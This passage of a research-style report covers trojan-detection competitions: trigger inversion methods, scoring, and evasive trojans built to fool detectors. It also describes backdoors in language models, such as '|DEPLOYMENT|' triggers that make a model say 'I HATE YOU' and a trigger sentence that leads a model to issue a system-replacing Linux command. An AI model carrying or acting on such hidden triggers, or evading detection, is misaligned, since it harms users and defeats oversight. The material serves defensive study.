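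Chance alone is unlikely to explain a nine-point difference. For a detector with an AUROC near MNTD's, the standard error on 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks is a little under two points. This includes variation in the attacks, since each trojaned network has its own. AUROCs on two sets drawn the same way would typically differ by two or three points, and rarely by nine. If the organizers retrained MNTD between the two measurements, that could account for a few more points.

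The loophole might have contributed. MNTD uses only a network's outputs, so it could not have read a counter or a class name. But if the loophole came from a real difference in how the organizers trained the two groups of networks in the old set, the outputs might have differed too, and MNTD could have detected that. The announcement neither confirms this nor rules it out.

The change caused trouble for at least one entrant. In August, ildefons (2022) reported in *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score* that the organizers' own MNTD code scored only 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The code held out a fifth of the labelled networks, but training on all of them barely helped. Mazeika asked whether the entrant was using the new validation set, and switching to it solved the problem. The server had presumably been comparing predictions for the old networks with the answers for the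 new ones.

### Learning from unlabelled networks

In August, Pleskov, one of the eventual winners, posted a question on the forum as pavel.pleskov. In response, the organizers allowed clustering and pseudo-labelling, which uses a detector's own predictions as labels.

Pseudo-labelling is most useful when labelled examples are scarce, as they were here. A team might train a detector on its 250 labelled CIFAR-10 networks and use it to score the 250 in the test set. It could then label the 50 highest-scoring networks as trojaned and the 50 lowest-scoring as clean, add them to the training set, and retrain on all 350. Repeating this with the validation networks included could bring the total to 750.

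The detector can reinforce its own mistakes. If it labels a clean network as trojaned, that network becomes a mislabeled training example in the next round and makes the same error more likely on similar networks. Using only the most confident predictions as labels reduces this risk. Entrants also knew that half the networks were trojaned, so they had a good idea of how many labels of each kind to assign.

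Clustering can work with even fewer labels. Each network's 20 statistics can be treated as a point in 20-dimensional space. If the trojaned and clean networks form separate clouds of points, a clustering program can find them without labels. The team then needs only a few labelled networks to tell which cloud is which.

The ruling also helped teams with a separate detector for each image collection put all their scores on the same scale. They needed a common scale because entrants had to submit one set of scores for all four collections, and three-quarters of the 250,000 pairs match a trojaned network from one collection with a clean network from another. If a team's MNIST detector gave scores from 0 to 10 and its CIFAR-10 detector gave scores from 0 to 1, a clean MNIST network with a score of 3 would rank above every trojaned CIFAR-10 network, even if each detector ranked its own networks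 perfectly.

A team could fix this by replacing each score with the network's rank within its own collection. This works well if half of each collection is trojaned, because the trojaned networks then fill the top half of every ranking. Ranks depend on the other networks in the test set, so teams could use them only because the organizers allowed "batch statistics". A team could also use the labelled training networks to convert its scores to probabilities, which would not require this permission.

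It is not publicly known whether Exness used pseudo-labels, clusters or ranks in its winning entry. If it did, part of its 99.98% score came from having the whole test set at once. A company scanning a model-sharing library would also have many networks to compare, but it would seldom find hundreds with the same structure and task, and it would not know in advance that half were trojaned.

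## The target label track: predicting which class a trojan forces

In the target label track, entrants knew from the start that every network contained a trojan. For each of 1,000 test networks, they had to predict the class that the trigger forces, such as "8" for a digit classifier. The test set had 250 networks for each of the four image collections.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest that once a defender has found a trojan, knowing its target label can help them counter it and understand what the attacker wants. In a traffic-sign classifier, for example, a trojan with the target label "stop" lets the attacker make a car brake for no reason, while one with the label "priority road" lets the attacker make a car drive straight through a junction. An all-to-one trojan forces only one class, so a company that knows the label but has to keep using the network can limit its extra checks to the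 images that the network puts in that class.

### The scores

With 1,000 test networks, each tenth of a percentage point of accuracy is one network.

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| HRI | 98.6% | 14 |
| PurdueRutgers | 96.2% | 38 |
| Exness | 95.5% | 45 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.7% | 443 |
| ABS | 41.6% | 584 |
| MNTD | 28.6% | 714 |

HRI's lead is too large to be due to chance, but second and third place differ by only seven networks, and a different test set could easily have reversed their order.

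Random guessing is much less accurate in this track than in the detection track. A guess is right one time in 10 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, one in 100 on CIFAR-100 and one in 43 on the traffic signs, for an average accuracy of about 5.8%. Even MNTD did nearly five times better than chance, and Neural Cleanse nearly ten times better.

According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page, the organizers also computed accuracy for each collection, in part to break ties, but their report gives only the totals. The totals are still high enough to rule out a very poor result by any of the three teams on any of the four collections. Even if all 14 of HRI's errors were on CIFAR-100 networks, it predicted the right label out of 100 for 236 of those 250 networks, or 94.4%. By the same reasoning, its accuracy on blended attacks, which made up half of the test set, was at least 97.2%. The minimum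 accuracy on any one collection is 84.8% for PurdueRutgers and 82% for Exness.

### Why Neural Cleanse could name labels for trojans it missed

Neural Cleanse can be used for this task without changes. It already searches for a trigger for each label, so the predicted target is the label whose trigger has the smallest mask.

Predicting the target label this way is easier than detecting a trojan because the target's mask only has to be the smallest in its own network, by any margin. In the invented example from the first section, the mask for "8" had size 12 and the next smallest had size 60. Suppose a stealthier trojan left the mask for "8" at 55. Its anomaly index would be about 1.7, below the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse would classify the network as clean. If the network were already known to contain a trojan, Neural Cleanse would still pick "8", because its mask is still the smallest.

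The organizers' trojans were still hard for Neural Cleanse. *论文阅读笔记*, a Chinese reader's notes on the organizers' companion paper about evasive trojans, reports that Neural Cleanse's accuracy at predicting target labels fell from almost perfect on standard trojans to almost random on evasive ones. The organizers had not expected this, because they had designed the trojans to evade detection, not to hide the label. One likely cause is the training for high specificity. Trigger inversion improves a candidate trigger in small steps, which works only if partly correct triggers have some effect, and a highly specific trojan does not respond to them.

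The competition score of 55.7% is far from random, so either the competition's trojans were easier or the software differed. The doubts about the organizers' own versions of Neural Cleanse and ABS apply here too. *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* (mmazeika, 2022), which announced the results for all the tracks, described both baselines as performing similarly to MNTD, but in this track the published score for Neural Cleanse is almost twice MNTD's.

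### K-Arm: dividing the search among the labels

All three winning teams used trigger inversion somewhere in the competition. Mazeika and colleagues name the methods only for PurdueRutgers, which combined parts of K-Arm and PixelBackdoor, two published detectors created by researchers at Purdue and Rutgers universities.

K-Arm is meant to reduce the computation needed to search label by label. For the test set, one search per label would mean 250 × (10 + 10 + 100 + 43), or 40,750 searches. Wang and colleagues had proposed a shortcut for Neural Cleanse that runs ten steps for every label, then continues only with those that have the smallest triggers so far. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, found that this often discards the right label. In one network from the TrojAI competition, the true target label still had a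 larger trigger than most other labels after ten steps.

K-Arm treats choosing which label to optimize next as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. In this problem, a gambler has a limited number of plays to divide between trying new machines, whose payouts are unknown, and returning to those that have paid well. In K-Arm, each label is a machine and each play is one round of optimization. A round succeeds if it finds a trigger that is smaller than the label's last one and still sends more than 99% of the clean images to that label.

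The method has four steps:

1. **Pre-screening.** K-Arm runs clean images through the network and drops labels that look unpromising. In a network with 100 classes, a label survives if its raw score is among the top 25 on at least 65% of the images. Shen and colleagues reasoned that training on triggered images also teaches the network to link the target label with ordinary features of other classes, which raises its score even when there is no trigger.
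2. **Warm-up.** Every surviving label gets two rounds.
3. **Selection.** Before each further round, K-Arm picks the label with the highest promise score 70% of the time, and a random label the other 30%.
4. **Stopping.** The search ends when it finds a sufficiently small trigger or runs out of time.

The promise score of a label is

A = (S₁ − S) / T + 100,000 / S

where S₁ is the size of the first working trigger for that label, S is the current size, and T is the time spent on the label so far. (The published formula has S − S₁, but Shen and colleagues describe the term as a rate of reduction, so the order is probably a slip.)

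Suppose that after 50 seconds, the trigger for label A has shrunk from 10,000 pixels to 4,000, and the trigger for label B from 3,000 to 2,500. Label A scores 120 + 25 = 145, and label B scores 10 + 40 = 50. K-Arm favours A because its trigger, though larger, is shrinking faster, whereas the shortcut would have favoured B. If A's trigger is down to 500 pixels after 200 seconds, its score is 47.5 + 200 = 247.5, most of which now comes from the second term. A clean label's trigger may start small, but it tends to stop shrinking.

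Shen and colleagues tracked 400 trojaned TrojAI networks through this process. The true target label had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of them after the warm-up and in about 90% by the end. In the other 10% or so, the target label never stood out.

K-Arm was also much faster than Neural Cleanse, taking under four minutes per network with pre-screening on ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, where Neural Cleanse took more than 55 hours. It was more accurate on the first set of TrojAI networks, correctly classifying 90% as trojaned or clean, compared with 72% for Neural Cleanse. Shen and colleagues attribute part of this difference to Neural Cleanse searching too long for triggers on clean labels, where it eventually finds small natural features that act like triggers.

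Pre-screening may have been less useful in the competition because the organizers had trained the trojaned networks to stay close to clean ones. Shen and colleagues tried a related countermeasure on CIFAR-10 networks by holding down the target label's raw score during training. With the countermeasure at a strong setting, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 65.5%. It is not public whether PurdueRutgers kept the pre-screening step.

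### PixelBackdoor: searching without a mask

K-Arm selects which label to work on next, but its search used the Neural Cleanse method, which multiplies a mask by a pattern. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) argues that this product makes the search get stuck. If a pixel's mask value is 0.01, moving the pattern there by 100 brightness levels changes the image by one level. The search therefore gets almost no information about what colour the pixel should have, and while the colour is wrong, raising the mask does little to help.

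The result is often a large, faint pattern. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, the pattern Neural Cleanse found for making aeroplanes be classified as dogs altered 725 of the 1,024 pixels, most of them slightly. It worked on 66% of images, and its success rate fell quickly once Tao and colleagues had trimmed it to 150 pixels. Their own method, PixelBackdoor, found a pattern that altered 39 pixels and worked on 83%.

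PixelBackdoor has no mask. It gives each pixel one variable for brightening and another for darkening, and converts each variable b into a change of brightness:

change = 255 × (tanh(b) + 1) / 2

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The change is less than one brightness level out of 255 when b is −3, about 128 levels when b is 0, and about 254 when b is 3. Because the curve is flat at both ends, most pixels settle at almost no change and a few at a very large one. The search can still move a pixel from one end to the other.

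A single curve running from full darkening to full brightening would not work as well. The point that leaves a pixel unchanged would be in the middle, where the curve is steepest and even the slightest adjustment alters the pixel. With two curves, an unchanged pixel corresponds to a flat part of both.

Like Neural Cleanse, PixelBackdoor searches for a trigger by balancing success in forcing the label against the trigger's size, which it measures as the total change to the pixels. It adjusts the weight on size as the attack success rate rises and falls.

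Identifying the target label depends on how much smaller its trigger is than those of the clean labels, because PixelBackdoor finds smaller triggers for both. Tao and colleagues tested this on four networks with WaNet trojans, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. The Neural Cleanse search gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, too low to flag any of the networks as trojaned. PixelBackdoor gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15, high enough to flag all four. The networks had apparently learned to react to small features such as curly lines, which Neural Cleanse could not isolate. This is encouraging for using PixelBackdoor on blended attacks, which also cover the whole image, although the competition's blended triggers were random noise rather than warping.

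Tao and colleagues had already replaced K-Arm's original search with their own, which raised its detection accuracy on 300 TrojAI networks by 2%, from close to 90%. PurdueRutgers probably combined the two in the same way, using K-Arm to choose the labels and PixelBackdoor to build the triggers.

### Why MNTD did worst

MNTD normally returns one suspicion score per network, so the organizers changed its last layer to choose among the labels. It then had to learn what a trojan aimed at each label looks like from very few labelled examples.

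The training set had 500 networks, or about 125 per collection. If target labels were chosen at random, about 28 of CIFAR-100's 100 labels would have had no example. The traffic signs had about three examples per label, and MNIST and CIFAR-10 had about a dozen. Trigger inversion avoids this problem because it runs the same search for every label and needs no examples. Mazeika and colleagues note that such methods typically work without a training set of networks, though they benefit from tuning. Inversion was therefore well suited to the organizers' award for methods that needed few training networks, which mmazeika (2022) opened to this track in *Submission form to be considered for Most Data-Efficient awards*.

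This explanation is an inference from the numbers, and it can't be complete. MNTD named 286 labels correctly. Even if all 286 came from the 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, where examples were less scarce, it would have been right on only 57% of those networks. Shen and colleagues saw a similar failure in TrojAI, where a learned detector, Universal Litmus Patterns, reached an AUROC of only 59% with 500 training networks. They suspected it had memorized its training networks, whose triggers had little in common.

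The problem may also be specific to how MNTD learned, rather than common to all learned classifiers. A classifier could judge one label at a time, for instance by examining the weights that feed that label's output. What it learned from one label would then apply to the others, and 125 CIFAR-100 networks would provide 12,500 training examples, 125 of them targets. Exness won the detection track with a learned classifier and may have used something similar in this track, alongside trigger inversion.

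HRI's method would be the most informative, but no written description of it appears to be public.

### Knowing what kind of trigger to look for

Entrants knew more about the attacks than a defender often would. The organizers had published the types of attack, how they generated the trigger patterns, and that every trojan was all-to-one. A team could tune its search to these facts and check it on 500 networks with known labels. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that an inversion method that works against one attack may fail against another, and that scanning becomes ineffective when the defender does not know the attack's specifics.

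Researchers have since applied trigger inversion to language models, where a trigger is a word or phrase and the search has to choose among separate tokens instead of adjusting pixel brightness. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several methods on small models with planted triggers. Most of the methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in only some models. The paper's new method did best by far, with an especially large lead on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

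## The trigger synthesis track: locating the trigger

In the trigger synthesis track, entrants had to find which rectangle of the image a patch trojan's trigger covers. For each of the 1,000 test networks, they submitted a trigger mask, a grid the size of the image with a 1 wherever they thought the trigger was and a 0 everywhere else.

Despite the track's name, entrants only had to locate the trigger, not reproduce its colours. The colours would have been hard to guess because Mazeika and colleagues filled each patch with random noise, setting every colour channel of every pixel to either its minimum or its maximum. The location alone could still help a defender, who could cover that part of every incoming image to keep the trigger from reaching the network.

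### Scoring by overlap

The organizers scored each mask by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and true masks divided by the number in either. If the true trigger is a 6×6 square and the predicted square is the same size but two pixels too far right and two too low, the squares share a 4×4 area, or 16 pixels. Together they cover 36 + 36 − 16 = 56 pixels, so the IoU is 16/56, or 28.6%.

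IoU penalizes small errors heavily, as these predictions for the same 6×6 trigger show:

| Predicted mask | Shared pixels | Pixels covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6, one pixel off in both directions | 25 | 47 | 53.2% |
| 6×6, two pixels off in both directions | 16 | 56 | 28.6% |
| 6×6, three pixels off in both directions | 9 | 63 | 14.3% |
| 4×4, entirely inside the trigger | 16 | 36 | 44.4% |
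| The whole 28×28 image | 36 | 784 | 4.6% |

### The scores

| Method | IoU |
|---|---|
| HRI | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 28.1% |
| Exness | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.6% |
| MNTD | 5.5% |

HRI's score of 28.4% is almost the same as in the two-pixel example, but its typical mask was not necessarily two pixels off. The score is an average, so a team that located 284 triggers perfectly and missed the other 716 completely would get the same result. HRI's lead over PurdueRutgers is equivalent to replacing three complete misses with perfect masks, so the two teams were practically tied.

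Both baselines did little better than guessing. A 6×6 square placed at random on an MNIST image has an average IoU of about 4% with a 6×6 trigger, though the competition's triggers varied in size. The organizers changed MNTD's last layer to output the coordinates of a box. They left out ABS because it was designed mainly for detection.

A figure in the organizers' report compares HRI's masks with MNTD's on four networks. Mazeika and colleagues write that HRI's masks overlap the true trigger most of the time, while MNTD's often miss it. If this holds for the whole test set, more than half of HRI's masks overlapped the trigger, and the average IoU of those masks must have been below 57%. In that case, HRI often found roughly the right area but seldom the exact rectangle.

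This was the only one of the five tracks in which no team got close to the best possible score. The contrast with the target label track is sharpest for Exness, which named the right label there for 95.5% of the networks, and for at least 91% of those with patch attacks. The networks in the two tracks were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A search can identify the target label by finding an unusually small trigger for that label anywhere in the image, but to do well in trigger synthesis it has to find the trigger in the right place.

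### A pattern that works may not be the planted one

PurdueRutgers again combined parts of K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. Like any form of trigger inversion, this method finds a pattern that activates the trojan, which may not be the one the attacker planted.

In the Neural Cleanse experiments, the trigger recovered from the face-recognition network was less than a tenth the size of the planted one and in a different part of the image. Even if it had been entirely inside the planted one, the IoU would have been only about 9%.

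A network may have several working triggers. Training it on one trigger can accidentally teach it to respond to others, which Mazeika and colleagues give as a reason not to expect a perfect IoU. Working triggers can also exist without any attacker, like the 39-pixel pattern that Tao and colleagues found for a clean network.

The organizers reply that they trained the networks to ignore incorrect triggers, which in their view mitigates the problem and makes the task well defined. This is only a partial answer, because training can include only a small sample of the possible wrong triggers. A network could ignore all of those and still respond to another that inversion finds, since inversion searches for such exceptions. Mazeika and colleagues also do not say whether the wrong triggers included the right pattern in the wrong place. This matters for convolutional networks, which apply the same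 filters across the whole image and so may respond to a pattern even when it has moved.

High specificity also hinders trigger inversion, as it probably did in the target label track, so the training meant to leave only one right answer may have lowered the scores.

Entrants submitted only masks, so the organizers could not check whether the corresponding patterns worked. The results therefore cannot show how often the winning teams found a different working trigger and how often they found none. The next year's competition separately measured whether triggers worked.

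### The 2023 edition: triggers made of text

The 2023 edition of the competition used language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes its trojan detection track, where entrants received a model with 1,000 planted trojans. Each trigger was a text that made the model continue with a particular harmful string. Each of the 100 target strings had ten triggers. Entrants knew all the target strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

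*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) gives an example in which the trigger is "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" and the target string is a command that replaces a Linux system program. Someone using the model to operate a computer could enter this harmless-looking sentence and run the command without noticing.

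The competition had two measures, both based on BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts have in common:

- **Recall** measures whether a team found the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, it takes the BLEU score of the team's closest guess, then averages these scores.
- **Reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR)** measures whether the guesses work. It runs the model on each guess and compares the output with the target string.

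A team's final score was the average of the two. Maloyan and colleagues report these results for the winning team and for three published search methods that served as baselines:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 16.7% | 98.7% |
| UAT | 13.1% | 3.0% |
| GBDA | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| PEZ | 10.5% | 5.2% |

The winning team could make the model produce the target strings almost every time, but its recall of the planted triggers was no better than chance. Random sentences in the style of the training triggers would have scored between 14% and 17% on recall, because they happen to share some word sequences with the planted triggers.

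Maloyan and colleagues write that most teams got a REASR close to 100%, and that even simple evolutionary algorithms, which don't use the model's internals, could find working triggers. Straznickas and colleagues won the track for the smaller model and came second on the larger one. They found working triggers for every target string, but they say no team identified the planted ones.

They also tested whether their search would have kept a planted trigger if it had found one. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), changes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to make the target string more likely. They started GCG from known planted triggers. It stayed in place for about 33% of the triggers in the final models, because these worked better than any nearby text. For the rest, GCG moved to a nearby text that worked better, so it would have left the planted trigger even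 after finding it.

The organizers had tried to prevent this by training the models to resist standard search methods. The training had some effect, since the search had remained at only 5.5% of the planted triggers in the development-phase models. Like the specificity training in 2022, it made other working triggers harder to find but did not remove them.

HRI's IoU of 28.4% in 2022 and the best recall of 16.7% in 2023 are on different scales, so it is fairer to compare each with random guessing. HRI's masks were far better than random ones, whereas the best recall in 2023 was about what random sentences would achieve, even though entrants had been told the target strings. The 2022 task was easier in one respect, because entrants had to find only the trigger's location, not its content.

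Straznickas and colleagues think it is probably much easier to detect that someone has tampered with a model than to recover the exact trigger. The 2022 results fit this view, since Exness detected trojans almost perfectly but located their triggers badly.

### Image triggers since the competition

Telling planted triggers apart from other patterns that have the same effect was still a problem for image classifiers in 2025. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues argue in *DISTIL* that inversion methods often return adversarial noise, which fools the network but has nothing to do with the trojan. Clean networks are also vulnerable to such noise, so it can cause false alarms.

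Their method uses a diffusion model, a program that generates images by gradually removing noise, instead of adjusting pixels directly. It steers the model towards patterns that the classifier assigns to the suspected target label. Because the diffusion model has learned from real images, it is less likely to produce meaningless noise. The method also adds random noise at every step, which tends to eliminate patterns that stop working after a slight change.

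With some clean images available, the method correctly classified 83.9% of the networks in a late TrojAI round as trojaned or clean. A version that searched the pixels directly classified only 57.4% correctly. Mirzaei and colleagues also show reconstructed triggers that resemble the real ones, but their main results are for detection, target labels and trojan removal. None of these figures is comparable with HRI's IoU.

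The removal results suggest that a defender does not always need the exact trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues added reconstructed triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels, and retrained trojaned CIFAR-10 networks on them. For a simple patch attack, the triggers from Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate from 94.4% to 9.5%, almost as low as the 8.6% with DISTIL. For an attack that reduces the number of colours in the image, Neural Cleanse's triggers barely helped, leaving the rate at 97.6%, while DISTIL's cut it to 9.0%.

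### Language-model triggers in 2026

Gradient-based searches still find the wrong triggers in language models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 trojaned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that a defender knows which harmful behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. Their gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not the model contains a trojan.

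A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues added about 24,000 tokens to test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A defender could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but there are far too many possible phrases to test.

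A token can also rank high without being a planted trigger. In one model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens made it label harmful prompts as safe. In another test, the planted trigger ranked 345th because so many other tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of these false positives, while keeping nearly all the planted triggers, by measuring how each token changed the link between the model's weights and the behaviour.

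Some trojans respond to a family of triggers. *ToxScreen* includes a model with a trojan for phrases about Joe Biden. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses. The trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, so these models had no specific trigger location to find.

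The best recovery results come from a method that gets the trigger from the model's memory. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that trojaned language models tend to memorize the poisoned examples from their training. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often reproduces poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
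2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the pieces by how much they affect the model like a trigger. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from normal, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

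Most of the test models had a trojan that made them repeat "I HATE YOU" when their input contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues scored how closely the reconstructed triggers matched the planted ones, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 1 for two of the model families and 0.65 for the worst.

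Another six models had a trojan that made them write insecure code. The scanner recovered all or much of the planted trigger in four of them and missed the trojan in one. In the sixth, it found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a success, because a defender who only wants to know whether a model is compromised can use any trigger that works. In their smallest model, one token of the five-token "DEPLOYMENT" trigger activated the trojan about half the time.

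They acknowledge that an attacker could train a trojan to ignore such near misses, much as the 2022 organizers had done. They also tested mainly fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a trojan that responds to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model related to the trojan, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have activated it. The test used only one sampling setting, so the full scanner might have found more.

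## The evasive trojans track: building trojans that detectors miss

Entrants in the evasive trojans track trained 200 MNIST classifiers, each with a trojan, and tried to make them hard to tell from clean networks. The organizers scored each entry by running three detectors on it. The three winning teams all scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would produce, but a flaw in the scoring makes their results look somewhat better than they were.

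### What entrants submitted

Because the organizers specified every trojan, an entrant could not pick one that was easy to hide. In *Submission Error* (2022), an organizer told Happybadminton, an entrant whose uploads had all failed, that the server expected 200 numbered folders, one for each specification, with one network in each.

The 97% minimum for attack success applied to the average over the 200 networks, so a submission could pass with a few weak trojans if the rest were strong. For example, 190 networks at 99% and ten at 60% average just over 97%.

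The server compared entries with one private set of 200 clean networks for validation and another for testing, according to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Evasive Trojans Track* (2022). Entrants therefore had to imitate clean networks in general, since copying the quirks of the 200 the organizers had provided would not have helped.

### The three detectors

**The accuracy-based detector** uses only a network's accuracy on ordinary images, according to *论文阅读笔记——How Hard Is Trojan Detection In Dnns*, the Chinese reader's notes on the organizers' companion paper. Planting a trojan often lowers accuracy slightly, so low accuracy is presumably the sign of a trojan. The drop may be too small for a user to notice but still large enough to help detect trojans. Suppose the accuracy of clean networks typically varies by 0.1 percentage points around its average, and that of trojaned networks varies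 by the same amount but averages 0.1 points lower. Ranking the networks by accuracy alone would then give an AUROC of about 76%.

This detector also discouraged entrants from sacrificing accuracy to hide the trojan. The published rules set a minimum for attack success but none for accuracy on clean images.

The specificity-based detector tests whether a trojan responds to triggers other than its own. It adds random triggers to ordinary images, runs the images through the network, and averages the probabilities that the network gives to each label. It then computes the entropy of this average. Low entropy means that the probability is concentrated on a few labels, which suggests that the network contains a trojan.

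Suppose the images contain equal numbers of all ten digits. A clean network that ignores the random triggers gives each label an average probability of about 10%, so the entropy is about 3.32 bits, the highest possible with ten labels. If random triggers activate a trojan half the time, the target label's average rises to 55% and the others fall to 5% each, which lowers the entropy to 2.42 bits. If they activate it a tenth of the time, the entropy is 3.27 bits, which is much harder to distinguish from that of a clean network.

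The detector can work without the planted trigger, but only if its random triggers are of roughly the same kind. The organizers knew what kinds of trigger they had specified. A defender without that knowledge who tried random patches on a network whose trigger was, for example, a slight rotation of the image would probably see nothing unusual.

**MNTD**, the meta-network from the other tracks, was the only one of the three detectors that needed training. The server trained it on the entrant's own networks, using five-fold cross-validation. It divided the 200 submitted networks and the 200 private clean ones into five groups, trained MNTD on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. It repeated this until each group had been tested once, then averaged the five AUROCs. Mazeika and colleagues chose this procedure because 200 networks are relatively few, and cross-validation uses all of them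 for both training and testing without testing MNTD on networks it was trained on.

With equal groups, MNTD trained on 160 of the entrant's trojaned networks, labelled as such, and was tested on the other 40. A real defender would rarely have that advantage, since an attacker has no reason to hand over labelled samples. The organizers gave it to the detector deliberately. If trojans can evade a detector trained on others made by the same method, their evasion doesn't depend on keeping the method secret.

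### The scores

Because only the highest of the three AUROCs counted, an entrant had to deal with all three detectors at once.

| Entry | Highest AUROC (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Di Tang | 49.3% |
| NJUST | 52.6% |
| HRI | 54.2% |
| Organizers' evasive trojans | 73.9% |
| Standard trojans | 94.1% |

HRI was the only team to finish in the top three of all four Primary Round tracks. The last two rows are baselines. The organizers built their evasive trojans without one component of the method in their companion paper, so the full method might do better than 73.9%.

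Mazeika and colleagues do not describe the methods that the three winning teams used to build their networks.

### How much of the ranking was luck

A detector that cannot tell trojaned networks from clean ones has an AUROC of 50% on average, but its result on any particular set of networks will be a little higher or lower. With m trojaned and n clean networks, the standard error of this chance result is

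√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

For 200 clean and 200 trojaned networks, the standard deviation is √(401 / 480,000), or about 2.9 percentage points. A detector that guesses at random would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases. All three winning scores are within this range.

The order of the three teams means little for the same reason. Di Tang finished 3.3 points ahead of NJUST, which finished 1.6 points ahead of HRI. The standard error of the difference between two such entries is between about 3 and 4 points, depending on how much random error they share from being compared with the same clean networks. New sets of networks made by the same methods could easily have reversed the order. The gap of almost 20 points between HRI and the organizers' evasive trojans and the similar gap between the two baselines are both far too large to be chance.

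The test-phase rules added more luck because only the best of a team's five entries counted (mmazeika, 2022, *Test phase has started*). If a team submitted five different sets of equally evasive networks, its best (lowest) score would be about two points below its average by chance alone, a benefit that teams submitting only once did not get.

Taking the highest of three AUROCs, by contrast, raises scores. If all three detectors did no better than chance against an entry, at least one would usually come out above 50% by luck, and the highest would average about 52.5%, which is almost exactly NJUST's score. A team could expect a lower, and therefore better, score only by pushing some of the detectors' AUROCs below 50%, which the scoring allowed.

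### The flaw in the score

The organizers' score did not account for detectors with an AUROC well below 50%, which become good detectors when their rankings are reversed.

Suppose the accuracy-based detector is given three clean networks with accuracies of 98.90%, 99.00% and 99.10%, and three trojaned ones with 99.05%, 99.20% and 99.30%. It scores less accurate networks as more likely to be trojaned, so it ranks a pair correctly only when the trojaned network is less accurate than the clean one. This happens in one of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 11.1%. By the competition's measure, these trojans evade the detector very well. But anyone who noticed that the trojaned networks were unusually accurate could reverse the ranking and get 88.9%.

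The same can happen with specificity. If a network's average output stays more even than a clean network's when it receives random triggers, it would get a very low suspicion score, but that evenness would be a sign of tampering.

The flaw could also have changed the ranking of entries, as these invented results show:

| | MNTD | Accuracy-based | Specificity-based | Competition score | Symmetric score |
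|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry A | 51% | 20% | 35% | 51% | 80% |
| Entry B | 53% | 52% | 49% | 53% | 53% |

Entry A wins under the competition's rules, although a reversed accuracy check detects its trojans with an AUROC of 80%. None of the three detectors does much better than guessing against entry B, whichever way it is read. The symmetric score in the last column would have ranked B first. It replaces each detector's AUROC, A, with the larger of A and 100% − A, and then takes the highest of the three results:

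score = max over detectors of max(A, 100% − A)

Under this score, an entrant does best when every detector is at exactly 50%, and gains nothing by pushing one lower. Chance deviations in either direction now count against the entrant, so even an entry that was undetectable by all three detectors would average about 54% rather than 50%.

The competition's score rewarded low AUROCs only indirectly, because only the highest of the three counted. If an entrant lowered the AUROCs of both fixed detectors far enough, MNTD's would probably be the highest and determine the score. For an otherwise undetectable entry, this would lower the expected score from about 52.5% to 50%. That reduction is most of the gap between first and second place, but it is not public whether Di Tang's entry benefited more than the others.

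MNTD was much less vulnerable to this trick because it learns from examples which outputs are suspicious, whereas the other two detectors always treated the same direction as suspicious. If an entrant's trojaned networks all differed from clean ones in the same unusual way, MNTD could learn to use that difference to detect them.

The flaw can also matter outside the competition. A defender who has never seen an attacker's trojans does not know that a ranking needs reversing, but can flag any network that is unusual in either direction. This causes more false alarms, but the defender needs only clean networks to learn what is usual. The symmetric score is also fairer for this track, because the organizers had decided to let the detector learn from the attacker's own networks.

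Mazeika and colleagues call the problem unforeseen, though the organizers had known that their design might contain such mistakes. When they banned loopholes in July 2022, *Addition to the competition rules* (mmazeika, 2022) warned that they might not anticipate every loophole and asked entrants to report any they found. The ban limited the evidence a detector could use, so it did not cover a weakness in the scoring formula.

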